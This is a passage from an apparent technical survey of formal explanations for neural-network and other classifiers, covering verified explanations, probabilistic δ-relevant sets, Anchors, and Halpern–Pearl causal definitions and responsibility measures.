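When no further batch passes, FAME tests the remaining features one at a time against the bounds. The resulting explanation is fully guaranteed but may still contain unnecessary features, because the bounds are loose. A final pass removes them. Adversarial attacks, which are quick searches for a counterexample, first identify features that have to stay. FAME can safely fix many of these at once, because a counterexample remains valid however many other features are freed. VeriX+ then tests the rest with an exact verifier.

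The experiments used two networks for digits, with ε at 0.05, and two for traffic signs, with ε at 0.01. Each cell of the table gives the average number of features in the explanation, then the average time.

| Method | MNIST, fully connected | MNIST, convolutional | GTSRB, fully connected | GTSRB, convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX+ alone | 280.16; 13.87 s | 159.78; 56.72 s | 313.42; 56.18 s | 338.28; 185.03 s |
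| One round, exact choice | 441.05; 4.4 s | 181.24; 5.59 s | 236.85; 9.68 s | 372.66; 12.45 s |
| One round, greedy choice | 448.37; 0.35 s | 190.29; 0.51 s | 243.18; 0.97 s | 379.34; 1.35 s |
| Repeated rounds, exact choice | 229.73; 14.30 s | 124.9; 12.35 s | 331.84; 12.28 s | 322.42; 17.63 s |
| Repeated rounds, greedy choice | 225.14; 8.78 s | 122.09; 5.6 s | 332.74; 5.26 s | 322.42; 7.42 s |
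| Repeated rounds, greedy choice, final pass | 224.41; 13.72 s | 113.53; 33.75 s | 332.66; 9.26 s | 322.42; 138.12 s |
| Candidate features for the final pass | 44.21 | 104.09 | 11.93 | 219.57 |

The full method was faster than VeriX+ on all four networks, though only barely on the first. Its explanations were shorter on three networks but longer on the fully connected traffic-sign network, at 332.66 features against 313.42, so the paper is wrong to say they are consistently smaller. In the same column, one round left about 240 features and repeated rounds left about 332, even though further rounds can only free more features. The paper does not explain this increase, and it makes the column hard to trust.

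The final pass removed very little. On the convolutional traffic-sign network it took more than two minutes and removed nothing, which suggests that the quickly computed bounds had already produced a minimal explanation. For many purposes one could skip the final pass.

FAME's appendix adds a harder case, a ResNet (a network with connections that skip layers) for CIFAR-10 with five convolutional layers and ε at 2/255. Exact methods ran out of time or memory on it. One round of bounds freed only 5.5 of the 1,024 pixels, while repeated rounds freed 476 in about 32 minutes, leaving an explanation of roughly 548 pixels. But the appendix reports only 241 freed pixels for the full procedure, which would leave 783. The later steps should not reduce the number of freed pixels, so these two figures are also inconsistent. Whichever is right, the explanation covers more than half the image, and nobody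 has shown that it is minimal.

### The choice of ε

The definitions leave the choice of ε to the analyst. In the VeriX paper, Wu and colleagues call this choice "non-trivial". For one handwritten 0, they found that no pixel was needed when ε was 1%, while a very large ε leaves few pixels free. The experiments in this section used values from 0.005 to 0.1 for traffic signs alone, so their explanation lengths are not directly comparable. FAME's averages also exclude every image that had no adversarial example within ε, for which the explanation is empty.

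Robust networks make this problem worse. In De Palma and colleagues' work on traffic signs, the larger network needed 287 features at ε = 0.1, while the smaller one needed 352 at ε = 0.05, and they conclude that the larger network is more robust. If no change within ε alters a network's prediction, the explanation is empty. Getting a non-empty explanation then requires a larger ε, which makes verification harder.

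An empty explanation is correct, but it shows only that there are no adversarial examples within the distance bound, not why the network chose the class. If a network classifies a 3 and an 8 robustly, the empty set explains both decisions. Instances of different classes never share an explanation that holds over all inputs, but they can share a local one, so a reader cannot apply a local explanation to inputs outside the bound.

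One response is to report how the explanation changes with ε instead of choosing a single value. For the two-pair example, the thresholds 0.625 and 0.75 describe the network better than any one row of the table. Wu and colleagues do something similar for the handwritten 0, colouring each pixel by the value of ε at which it becomes irrelevant. This approach requires a new set of verifier calls for every value. Wu and colleagues also use the dependence on robustness in VeriX+, where they found that the length of an explanation helps to detect wrong predictions and inputs unlike the training data.

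In other applications, known variations in the input might suggest a value for ε, but the guarantee is easy to misread. The VeriX paper includes a network that uses images from a wing camera to estimate how far a taxiing aircraft is from the centre line. With ε at 5%, Wu and colleagues suggest that modest changes, such as weather-related changes in brightness, would not compromise taxiing. But a change in the weather alters every pixel, including those in the explanation, and the proof holds only while those pixels keep their exact values. To cover such changes, the verifier would have to let every pixel vary, and if the proof then succeeded, the explanation would be empty.

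## The probabilistic view: a reason may fail on a small share of inputs

A distance limit shortens explanations by leaving most inputs out of the guarantee. On the probabilistic view, the guarantee covers all inputs again but may fail for a small share of them.

*Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) gives an example of why it might be reasonable to let a reason fail on a small share of inputs. A classifier has 1,000 binary features, the first with a weight of 1,000 and the others with a weight of 1 each. The class is 1 when the weights of the features that are on add up to at least 1,250. If every feature is on, an abductive explanation needs the first feature and any 250 others. If we instead fix only the first feature and set each of the others by a fair coin toss, about 500 of them will be on. The chance that fewer than 250 are on is below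 10^−50, so the 250 extra features in the abductive explanation only rule out inputs that would almost never occur under these coin tosses.

Strict explanations of real classifiers are also often too long to read. Those of Ignatiev and colleagues for handwritten digits had about 500 pixels. Researchers in this field often assume a person can handle at most nine features, citing the psychologist George Miller's 1956 paper on the limits of memory. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) write that strict explanations are commonly criticized as rigid, and that this is the main motive for probabilistic ones.

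### δ-relevant sets

Macdonald, Wäldchen, Hauch and Kutyniok took the idea from rate-distortion theory, which studies how few bits can carry a message if the receiver tolerates some error. In *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019), the features we fix play the part of the bits, and the error is the chance that the class changes when the other features are random. A set of features S is δ-relevant if

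Pr(κ(x) = c | xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in S) ≥ δ

where x is a random input. In words, an input that agrees with the instance on S gets the same class with probability at least δ.

Their analysis, which they extended in 2021, covered classifiers written as logical circuits, with binary features and every input equally likely. *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) applied the definition to classifiers of any form. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (Izza, Huang and colleagues, 2022) then defined a probabilistic abductive explanation as a subset-minimal δ-relevant set. If δ is 1 and there are finitely many inputs, each with nonzero probability, this is an ordinary abductive explanation.

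The symbols vary between papers. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva, 2023) uses T for the threshold and δ for the chance that an estimate of the probability is wrong by more than a set tolerance. In this report, δ always means the threshold.

In the two-pair example, suppose each input is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. Then each pair has at least one input equal to 1 with probability 3/4.

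| Held at 1 | Probability that the decision is 1 |
|---|---|
| nothing | 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16 |
| a1 | 3/4 |
| a1, b1 | 3/4 |
| a1, a2 | 1 |

For any δ up to 9/16, the only explanation is the empty set. Above 9/16 and up to 3/4, any single input is an explanation, and above 3/4 the explanations are the same four pairs as on the logical view. Researchers usually set δ between 0.9 and 0.99, which would give no shorter explanations here. Tolerating failures shortens an explanation only if the failures are rare, and in this network the decision still changes in a quarter of cases when one input is fixed.

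If δ is above 1/2, two instances with different classes cannot share an explanation, because each class would have to make up more than half of the same inputs. In this respect probabilistic explanations are better than local ones, which can be empty for both an image of a 3 and an image of an 8. However, an explanation of a refused loan may fit a few approved applications.

### A feature can lower the probability

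Fixing another feature never breaks a strict guarantee, so the deletion algorithm needs only one pass. But it can lower the probability that the class stays the same. For example, the classifier "x1 implies x2" outputs 0 only when x1 is on and x2 is off. At (1, 1) the class is 1, and three of the four possible inputs have that class, so the probability is 3/4 when no features are fixed. Fixing x1 at 1 excludes (0, 0) and (0, 1), which both have class 1, and the probability falls to 1/2. Fixing x2 at 1 instead raises it to 1. Each fixed feature excludes some inputs, and the probability rises or falls depending on how many of those have the right class.

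With δ at 3/4, a deletion pass that tests x2 first goes wrong.

| Step | Feature tested | Still fixed | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x2 | x1 | 1/2 | keep x2 |
| 2 | x1 | x2 | 1 | remove x1 |

The result is {x2}, although the empty set already reaches 3/4. The algorithm kept x2 only because x1 was still fixed at the time, and a second pass would remove it.

Because subset-minimal sets are hard to find, Izza and colleagues propose a weaker alternative, the locally minimal explanation. This is a δ-relevant set that stops being δ-relevant if we remove any one of its features. Their published algorithm makes a single pass, and the table shows that it can return a set that isn't locally minimal. Repeating the pass until it removes nothing ensures that the set is locally minimal.

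Even then, the result may be far from subset-minimal. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three binary features, where the class is 0 when exactly two of them are on and 1 otherwise. The input (1, 1, 1) has class 1, as do five of the eight possible inputs, so the empty set is enough when δ is 5/8. But if we free any one feature and keep the other two at 1, one of the two possible inputs has class 0, and the probability of class 1 is only 1/2. The algorithm therefore cannot remove any single feature, and it returns all three when none is needed.

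For some classifiers, locally minimal explanations are always subset-minimal. Arenas and colleagues prove this for classifiers where switching a feature on can never change the class from 1 to 0, if all inputs are equally likely. Subercaseaux and colleagues prove it for linear models, which compare a weighted sum with a threshold, if the features are independent. Exceptions also seem rare in practice. When Izza and colleagues checked their locally minimal explanations for seven decision trees, at least 96.4% were subset-minimal at every threshold they tried.

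### Anchors

Anchors, the 2018 program by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, already searched for probabilistic reasons. It begins with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time, keeping the few most promising rules at each stage. A rule's precision is the probability that an input satisfying the rule gets the same class as the input being explained. Anchors estimates this by sampling inputs that satisfy the rule and running the classifier on them. The search stops when a rule's precision is above a threshold, 0.95 by default, with high statistical confidence. Anchors favors rules that apply to many inputs.

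Anchors can explain any classifier but, as *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) points out, its sampling cannot prove an explanation sufficient.

Izza and colleagues compared Anchors with their own method on decision trees, measuring precision over all possible inputs, weighted equally. On the Spambase emails, Anchors produced rules that averaged 28.0 features, with a precision of 65.3%, and took 835 seconds, even though it was given uniformly sampled data to match the measure. Their own explanations at δ = 0.95 averaged 3.8 features, with a precision of 96.5%, and took 0.01 seconds. On a dataset of chess endgames the two methods were close, with 3.6 features and 97.3% precision for Anchors against 4.0 features and 98.1% for theirs. The researchers also ran Anchors on the original training data, where it did badly on most datasets, but that test is unfair because the rules were chosen for a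 different distribution from the one used to score them.

### Computing the probability

Izza and colleagues were much faster because they could use the tree's structure. If binary features are independent and equally likely to be on or off, the probability of reaching a leaf starts at 1 and halves with each free feature tested on the path, and it is zero if the path contradicts a fixed value. Adding these probabilities over the leaves with the right class gives the exact probability of that class. For example, with both features free, a tree for "x1 implies x2" might test x1 first and output 1 if x1 is off, which contributes 1/2. If x1 is on, the tree tests x2 and outputs 1 if x2 is on, which contributes 1/4, for a total of 3/4. To find a smallest δ-relevant set, Arenas and colleagues write this sum as a logical formula and use a satisfiability solver to look for a set of at most k features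 that reaches the threshold.

Subercaseaux and colleagues found a shortcut for linear models that scores each feature by how far changing it would move the total towards the other class. When all inputs are equally likely, the best set of k features is the k with the highest scores. In their example, the weights are 5, 1, −3, 2 and −1, the threshold is 5 and the instance is (1, 0, 0, 1, 1), with a total of 6. The scores are 5, −1, 3, 2 and −1. The probability that the class stays the same is 1/4 with no features fixed, 1/2 with the first fixed, 7/8 with the first and third fixed, and 1 with the first, third and fourth fixed. With δ at 0.85, the smallest explanation is the first and third features.

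With hundreds of features, calculating these probabilities exactly takes too long, so the algorithm estimates them by sampling. Sampling cannot determine whether a probability is just above or just below δ. The algorithm therefore picks its actual threshold at random from a narrow range around δ, so that the probabilities it estimates are unlikely to fall very close to the threshold. With high probability, it then returns a smallest explanation for that threshold. This already takes a lot of computation with 500 features if the range extends 0.1 either side of δ and the algorithm may fail only 1% of the time. A slightly higher δ can also provably require many more features, so two analysts who choose almost the same threshold may get explanations of very different lengths.

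Sampling works for other classifiers too, though without a shortcut for choosing the features. Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva use a standard bound to show that about 18,400 random inputs are enough to estimate a probability to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, regardless of the number of features. A deletion pass makes one estimate per feature, so each estimate needs more than 95% confidence for the whole pass to be trustworthy. For thresholds very close to 1, they replace sampling with a program that approximately counts the solutions of a logical formula.

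Two other approaches date from 2021. Blanc, Lange and Tan's algorithm is efficient and succeeds with a certain probability. According to Subercaseaux and colleagues, its explanations are small relative to the average size of a smallest strict explanation over all instances, so the explanation for a given instance is not guaranteed to be as small as possible. Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck allow some inputs to be more likely than others. They first train a model of how the features are distributed in the data, of a kind that allows fast calculation, and use it to compute the probabilities.

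### How much shorter the explanations become

The table compares the average number of features in strict explanations and in locally minimal probabilistic ones. In every row, all inputs are equally likely. The decision-tree results come from the 2022 paper and the others from the 2023 paper.

| Classifier | Data (features) | Threshold | Strict | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Spambase (57) | 0.95 | 7.5 | 3.8 |
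| Decision tree | Letters (16) | 0.95 | 8.2 | 8.0 |
| Random forest | Ionosphere (34) | 0.95 | 21.5 | 2.9 |
| Random forest | German credit (21) | 0.95 | 12.3 | 3.2 |
| Random forest | Recidivism (15) | 0.95 | 7.9 | 5.8 |
| Random forest | Parity (10) | 0.95 | 6.8 | 6.4 |
| Binarized network | Digits 1 and 6 (784) | 0.99 | 25.6 | 9.0 |
| Binarized network | Digits 2 and 6 (784) | 0.99 | 18.6 | 12.0 |

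The savings vary greatly, and the parity data show why. Their class depends on whether an odd number of certain inputs are on, so changing any one of those inputs changes the class. If even one of them is left free, a classifier that has learned the rule keeps the same prediction with a probability of only 1/2.

A very short explanation may also reflect how common the class is. If a classifier labels 96% of all possible inputs "genuine", then at δ = 0.95 the empty set explains every "genuine" decision. This explanation is correct but gives no information about the particular case.

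Binarized networks, in the last two rows, are neural networks whose hidden units can only output −1 or 1. Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva trained seven of them, each to tell two digits apart in black-and-white images. Strict explanations averaged 19 to 30 pixels and probabilistic ones 9 to 13, which is close to a readable length. Computing a strict explanation took about half a second, but shortening it to a probabilistic one took between 28 seconds and nearly six minutes on average. For the network that distinguished 0 from 8, the program ran out of time on 11 of 100 images.

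Work on ordinary networks has been more theoretical. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) extends the definition to networks with continuous inputs and any distribution of features. To avoid slow searches, it proposes training the network to output a short reason with each prediction.

Bassan, Huang and Katz show that the trouble with deletion disappears if we average over instances. They draw one input at random, draw a second that agrees with it on the chosen features, and take the probability that both get the same class. For "x1 implies x2", this probability is 5/8 with nothing fixed, 3/4 with either feature fixed, and 1 with both fixed. Fixing x1 lowers the probability at (1, 1) but raises it on average. They prove that, for any classifier, fixing more features never lowers the average, so deletion always reaches a subset-minimal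 set. If the random inputs come from a dataset, the calculation is practical even for neural networks. But the resulting set describes which features matter to the classifier in general, whereas a refused applicant wants to know about her own case.

### The distribution behind the number

Subercaseaux and colleagues describe a bank customer who receives an explanation with δ = 0.95 for her refused loan. They take this to mean that 95% of applicants with such a profile would also be refused. Their algorithm doesn't establish that, because it treats every combination of the remaining features as equally likely, and real applicants are not distributed this way.

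The assumed distribution of inputs can change the result drastically. In the example with 1,000 features, fixing the first feature alone preserved the class with near certainty when each of the others was on with probability 0.5. If that probability is 0.2, as it might be if the features record which words appear in an email, only about 200 will be on. That is too few to preserve the class, so fixing the first feature works less than once in a thousand cases, even though the classifier and the instance are the same. The explanations of the binarized networks have a similar weakness, since their 99% refers to images in which all but about a dozen pixels are random.

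Using real data removes this problem but creates others. Under what Bassan, Huang and Katz call an empirical distribution, the random input is a row of a dataset. If an applicant is the only person in the data with her age and postcode, those two features preserve her class with probability 1, even if the classifier ignores both. Correlated features can also hide what a network uses. If a1 and a2 always have the same value in the two-pair example, holding a1 at 1 guarantees the decision. The explanation then omits a2, although the decision still depends on the second pair, because a2 is 1 in every row where a1 is 1.

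### When the exceptions matter

Even with the right distribution, an explanation may fail on the inputs that matter most. Suppose a college admits everyone who passed the entrance exam except people from one village, who make up 1% of those who passed. For a successful applicant from elsewhere, passing the exam is a probabilistic explanation at δ = 0.99. It is shorter than the strict explanation because it omits where she lives, but an inspector could use the strict explanation to prove discrimination, as in the case of Susan and the rich town.

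A probability offers even less protection when someone chooses the inputs deliberately. A spammer who knows the exceptions will send emails that fall within them, however rarely such emails would turn up by chance.

Marques-Silva describes probabilistic explanations as giving up some rigour to be shorter. If a solver can handle the classifier, it can look for a counterexample to the short explanation, and the reader can judge whether that counterexample is a rare exception. In the college's case, the solver would return an applicant from the village who had passed the exam.

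## The causal view: Halpern and Pearl on causes and explanations

A solver checks whether some features are enough for a decision by holding them at their actual values and working out what the classifier would do under every setting of the others. In the theory of causation, setting a variable to a chosen value is called an intervention. On the causal view, we should take our definition of a reason from that theory instead of inventing one for classifiers.

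Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published their definition of a cause in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern changed it again in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), and this version is now the usual one in work on classifiers. It concerns actual causality, which covers questions about particular events, such as whether one man's thirty years of smoking caused his cancer, or why a network gave one image its label. General claims such as "smoking causes cancer" are a separate subject.

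### Causal models and interventions

A structural causal model consists of variables and equations. Factors outside the model determine the values of some variables, called exogenous variables. Every other variable has an equation that gives its value in terms of other variables. A context is a setting of the exogenous variables. Because no variable depends on itself, either directly or through other variables, the context determines the value of every other variable. An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a chosen value and leaves the other equations unchanged.

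Halpern's standard example is a forest fire. L is 1 if lightning strikes, M is 1 if an arsonist drops a match, and F is 1 if the forest burns. The context determines L and M. If the fire needs both lightning and a match, the equation is F = min(L, M), and if either is enough, it is F = max(L, M). Suppose both happen, so the forest burns.

Under the usual legal test, A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. When a forest fire needs both lightning and a lit match, each passes this test. When both occur but either would be enough, neither passes, because the other would have burned the forest anyway, even though the fire certainly had a cause.

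### Actual causes

The modified definition repairs the test in two ways. It allows several facts to form one cause together, and it allows us to hold other variables at their actual values while we change the supposed cause. The facts X = x are an actual cause of an outcome φ in a given model and context if they meet three conditions:

- AC1: X = x and φ both actually hold.
- AC2: There are other values x′ for X, and a possibly empty set W of other variables with actual values w, such that setting X to x′ while holding W at w makes φ false.
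- AC3: No proper subset of X satisfies AC1 and AC2.

With M for the model and u for the context, Halpern writes AC2 as

(M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ

where the square brackets contain the interventions and ¬φ means that φ is false.

When either the lightning or the match is enough to start the fire, preventing it means changing both. The actual cause is therefore the pair, and Halpern calls each member part of a cause. The things we call causes in everyday speech are often only parts of causes in this sense.

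Holding W fixed makes a difference when changing X would also change something else. It is mainly useful in cases of preemption, which a later section covers, but it can also lead to odd verdicts. In one of Halpern's examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's coffee. An assassin then adds poison, which he would not have done without the antidote, and the victim survives. If we hold the poison in place and remove the antidote, the victim dies, so by this definition the antidote is an actual cause of his survival. Most people would disagree, since without the antidote there would have been no poison. Halpern's remedy is to disregard scenarios much less normal than what happened, such as the assassin adding poison when there is no antidote. Halpern concedes that nobody can prove a definition of causation right and that the best one can do is show it is useful.

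### Sufficient causes and explanations

An actual cause shows what would have prevented the outcome, whereas a sufficient cause is enough to bring it about. Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, restate the definition from Halpern's 2016 book. The facts X = x are a sufficient cause of φ if

- SC1: X = x and φ both actually hold.
- SC2: At least one member of X = x is part of an actual cause of φ.
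- SC3: Setting X to x makes φ true in every context.
- SC4: No proper subset of X satisfies SC1 to SC3.

When either lightning or the arsonist is enough to burn the forest, lightning alone is a sufficient cause, because it is part of the actual cause and burns the forest whatever the arsonist does.

SC2 excludes facts that guarantee an outcome without helping to cause it. In an example from Chockler and Halpern, B switches on A, and C is on whenever A or B is. All three are on. If A is on, C must be on, but switching off A alone would leave C on, because B is still on. Switching off B would switch off both A and C. B is therefore an actual cause of C being on by itself, and A is not part of any actual cause.

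Halpern defines an explanation relative to the set K of contexts that the person asking considers possible. X = x explains φ if four conditions hold. First, setting X to x makes φ true in every context in K. Second, in every context in K where X = x and φ both hold, at least one member of X = x is part of an actual cause of φ. Third, K contains at least one such context. Fourth, no proper subset of X, set to its values in x, meets the first two conditions.

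Few explanations meet this standard exactly, so Halpern also defines partial explanations and measures their goodness with two numbers, α and β. α is the probability that some conjunct of X = x is part of an actual cause of φ, given that the context is in K and that X = x and φ both hold. β is the probability that φ is true when we set X to x.

In the two-pair example, with each input independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, a1 = 1 has goodness (1, 3/4). The first number is 1 because a1 is part of an actual cause whenever a1 and the class are both 1, by itself if b1 is 0 and together with b1 if b1 is 1. The second is the probability that setting a1 to 1 gives class 1.

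β resembles the threshold δ from the probabilistic view, and the two measure the same probability when features are independent. They differ when features are correlated. For example, if a1 and a2 always have the same value, {a1} is δ-relevant even for δ = 1. But an intervention on a1 does not change a2, so β is still 3/4, and the dependence on the second pair remains visible. The drawback is that the intervention creates inputs that never occur, with a1 on and a2 off.

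Probabilistic explanations have no counterpart to α. Chockler and Halpern show why this is a problem with an example of an image of 21 black or white pixels. The label is 0 when the number of white pixels among the last twenty is even, except that if none of the twenty is white, the first pixel must be white too. Suppose that the number is even with probability 0.9 and that δ is also 0.9. The first pixel being white is then a probabilistic explanation of the label 0, because the exception makes the probability for the empty set slightly less than 0.9. Yet the first pixel is part of an actual cause only when none of the other twenty is white. If all the even patterns are equally likely, that happens in one of 524,288 cases, so α is almost zero.

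Unlike these definitions, the 2005 versions let W in AC2 take values it did not actually have, provided the outcome still occurs when X keeps its actual value. Lightning and match are then each a full cause of the fire, even when either would have been enough. The extra freedom also produces strange results. If a candidate wins by 17 votes to 2, the two opposing votes are not causes of the victory, but they become causes if a third candidate is on the ballot and gets no votes. Under the modified definition, they are not causes in either case. The 2005 definition of an explanation also has no counterpart to SC3, the condition that makes an explanation guarantee the outcome.

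### A classifier as a two-layer model

To apply the theory, Chockler and Halpern treat a classifier as a causal model with two layers, the input features and a single output. The context sets each feature, so a context is one input. The features determine the output, and no feature affects another. The model has no separate variables for the network's hidden units, because the equation for the output includes their computation.

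In this model, SC3 requires every input that agrees with the instance on X to get the same class. This is the formula for a weak abductive explanation. SC4 adds minimality, so a sufficient cause and an abductive explanation can differ only in SC2.

Chockler and Halpern's Theorem 1 shows that SC2 follows from the other conditions under five assumptions:

- The features do not affect one another.
- Every combination of feature values arises in some context.
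- The features include everything that the output depends on directly.
- At least one combination of values gives a different output.
- X consists of some of these features.

The proof takes a set of features Y whose values can be changed to give the instance a different class, where changing only a proper subset of Y could not do so. If Y shared no feature with X, the new input would keep all the actual values in X, and by SC3 it would keep its class. So Y includes a feature in X. Y is an actual cause, because changing it changes the class and changing any proper subset of it does not. A feature in X is therefore part of an actual cause, as SC2 requires.

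All five assumptions hold for any classifier that treats its input features as separate and doesn't give every input the same class. For such a classifier, a sufficient cause is exactly an abductive explanation.

An actual cause is likewise exactly a contrastive explanation. AC2 lets us hold some features at their actual values while changing X, but this makes no difference here because changing one feature doesn't change the others. AC2 therefore requires only that some new setting of X change the class, and AC3 requires that X be minimal. In the two-pair example with all inputs on, the actual causes are {a1, b1} and {a2, b2}.

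The wording of AC3 matters for features with more than two values. Chockler and Halpern's version compares X only with subsets that change to the same new values. Suppose two features, x1 and x2, are both 0, and the class changes if x1 becomes 2 or if both become 1. The only contrastive explanation is {x1}. Taken literally, Chockler and Halpern's wording would also admit {x1, x2}, since changing both to 1 changes the class and changing either one alone to 1 does not. Halpern's 2015 wording, which this section uses, excludes {x1, x2}.

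The hitting-set duality now implies that the sufficient causes of a decision are the minimal hitting sets of its actual causes, and vice versa. It also strengthens Theorem 1. If we remove a feature from an abductive explanation, the remaining features miss some contrastive explanation that the full set hit, so that contrastive explanation must contain the removed feature. Every member of a sufficient cause is therefore part of an actual cause, whereas SC2 requires this of only one member.

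The equivalence can fail when K leaves out some inputs. Chockler and Halpern write that, under the theorem's assumptions, we can drop the requirement about actual causes from the definition of an explanation. But the proof applies the guarantee to the input that changes the class, so K must contain that input. In the two-pair example, if K contains only inputs within 0.6 of the instance, no input in K changes the decision, and the distance-restricted abductive explanation is the empty set. The empty set contains no part of a cause, so it is not an explanation in Halpern's sense. Each single input is one instead, but "a1 was on" is hardly a better account of this network than the empty set.

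### Kelly and Chockler's lemmas

Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, set out to prove that causal and logical explanations are equivalent. In their model, each pixel either keeps its original value or is masked, for example with black. A single-context sufficient explanation is a minimal set of pixels that gives the original class when everything else is masked. A multi-context sufficient explanation must give that class in every context in a set K. A context might show some of the other pixels or put a different image behind the chosen ones. A necessary explanation is a minimal set of pixels that, when masked, changes the class of the original image.

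Their Lemma 4.1 equates multi-context explanations with explanations in Halpern's sense. When K contains all possible inputs, these are also the same as abductive explanations (Lemma 4.5), which agrees with Theorem 1. For images, this condition requires K to contain every combination of pixel values, but partial maskings of one photograph cover only a small fraction of them.

Lemma 4.7 states that contrastive explanations, single-context sufficient explanations and actual causes are equivalent. This is false when they are compared for the same instance. In the two-pair example with all inputs on and 0 as the masked value, {a1, a2} is a single-context sufficient explanation because these two inputs alone produce class 1. It is not a contrastive explanation, because turning them off leaves b1 and b2 on, which keeps the class at 1.

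The lemma holds if we start from the fully masked image, provided its class differs from the original's. With every input off, the two-pair network outputs 0, and the minimal sets of inputs that can change this are {a1, a2}, {a1, b2}, {b1, a2} and {b1, b2}. These are the contrastive explanations of the masked image's decision, and they match the single-context sufficient explanations of the original. Kelly and Chockler's formal condition starts from the masked image, so the lemma is sound when read this way. A reader who takes it to be about the original image will confuse pixels that are enough for the decision with pixels that could overturn it.

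Lemma 4.2 seems to have a misprint. As printed, if K includes the fully masked image, every multi-context explanation is contained in some single-context one. Each multi-context explanation should instead contain a single-context one, because a set that gives the right class in every context in K also gives it against the masked background, and so contains a minimal set that does.

An example with three pixels shows the difference. It is modeled on a photograph of a ladybug from Kelly and Chockler. A small patch of the photograph is enough for the label "ladybug", but adding a few more of the photograph's pixels changes the label to "newt", and the whole photograph is labeled "ladybug" again.

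| Visible pixels | Original class? |
|---|---|
| p | yes |
| p, q | no |
| p, r | yes |
| p, q, r | yes |
| any set without p | no |

The only single-context sufficient explanation is {p}. Across all partial maskings, {p} fails when q is also visible, so the only multi-context explanation is {p, r}, which strictly contains {p}. Masking either p or r changes the class of the full image, so the necessary explanations are {p} and {r}. The sufficient explanation {p} therefore shares no pixel with the necessary explanation {r}. Kelly and Chockler's Lemma 4.3 states that multi-context explanations, by contrast, always share a pixel with every necessary explanation, as the duality would lead us to expect.

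They also write that logical explanations are practical only for monotonic or linear models and so do not suit image classifiers. That is too strong. The real obstacle is size, since verifiers have produced such explanations for convolutional networks that are neither monotonic nor linear.

### Three voters

Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, brought the two goodness numbers into work on classifiers, with a small change to Halpern's definition that can alter the explanation completely. In every context where an explanation applies, their version requires it to contain a complete actual cause, while Halpern's requires only that some member of it be part of an actual cause.

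Chockler and Halpern compare the two requirements using an election with three voters, A, B and C. Each can vote for the only candidate or abstain, and one vote is enough to win. On Halpern's definition, "A voted for the candidate" explains the victory. A's vote guarantees the victory, and whenever A votes, that vote is part of the actual cause, which consists of all the votes cast.

Under the requirement of Mothilal and colleagues, A's vote does not explain the victory. If only A and C voted, the actual cause is the pair of votes, and no subset of {A} is an actual cause. Adding C's vote to the explanation does not help, because B may have voted as well. The only explanation is that all three voted, although any one vote would have been enough to win.

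This result depends on reading "actual cause" as a but-for cause, with no other variables changed. Mothilal and colleagues' printed definition allows the other features to take values they did not have. Under that definition, we could suppose that B and C abstained, and A's vote would then count as a cause. Chockler and Halpern consider the wording an oversight, and Mothilal and colleagues use but-for causes when they apply the definition to counterfactual methods.

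The two versions can differ widely in their goodness numbers. If every combination of votes is equally likely, A's vote has α = 1 and β = 1 on Halpern's definition. On the but-for version, α is only 1/4, because A's vote is decisive by itself only when B and C both abstain. In the two-pair example, {a1, a2} explains the decision on Halpern's definition but not on the but-for version, because turning off a1 and a2 doesn't change the decision when b1 and b2 are on. The but-for version instead accepts all four sets of three inputs. Each contains a whole pair, such as {a1, b1} in {a1, b1, a2}, and includes one input that the guarantee does not need.

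Mothilal and colleagues used the but-for version to test LIME and SHAP on income and credit data. On two of their three datasets, changing only features ranked outside the top three produced more inputs with a different class than changing any of the top three did. A feature that such methods rank first may therefore be neither necessary nor sufficient.

### Responsibility

If a vote is unanimous, each voter is part of the cause of the result, but we hold a voter less responsible when there were many others. In 2004, Hana Chockler and Halpern proposed measuring a fact's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other facts that we have to change before the outcome depends on this one. The degree is 0 if the fact is not part of any cause. Bertossi uses the same idea to score faulty components.

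For a classifier with binary features, a feature's responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest contrastive explanation that contains it. In the two-pair example, every input has responsibility 1/2. Each input's responsibility is lower, at 1/3, in a network that outputs 1 whenever at least two of four inputs are on, because three of the four must change to overturn the decision.

Some evidence suggests that the measure matches human judgement. Miller describes an experiment by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which groups of people played a triangle-counting game. A version of the measure was better than a simple counterfactual test at predicting how participants assigned responsibility.

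In *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae*, Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly (2025) tested explanation programs using responsibility as the correct answer. They generated random logical formulas and trained a network to compute each one without error. They compared each program's scores with the true degrees of responsibility on every possible input.

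Responsibility can be computed in two passes for formulas in which each variable occurs only once. The first pass moves up from the inputs and counts how many of them must change to flip each part of the formula. In "(a1 or b1) and (a2 or b2)" with everything on, flipping either "or" takes two changes, and flipping one "or" flips the whole formula. The second pass moves back down and counts how many other inputs must change before each input becomes decisive. Only b1 must change before a1 becomes decisive, so a1 has a responsibility of 1/2. Other formulas need a search through the whole truth table.

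The table gives the average distance from the true scores for formulas with ten variables. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.

| Program | Only "and" and "or" | Also "not" and "exclusive or" |
|---|---|---|
| B-ReX | 0.046 | 0.072 |
| DeepLift | 0.072 | 0.109 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.075 | 0.105 |
| Saliency | 0.146 | 0.122 |
| Shapley values | 0.175 | 0.269 |
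| KernelSHAP | 0.206 | 0.303 |
| Input × gradient | 0.487 | 0.342 |

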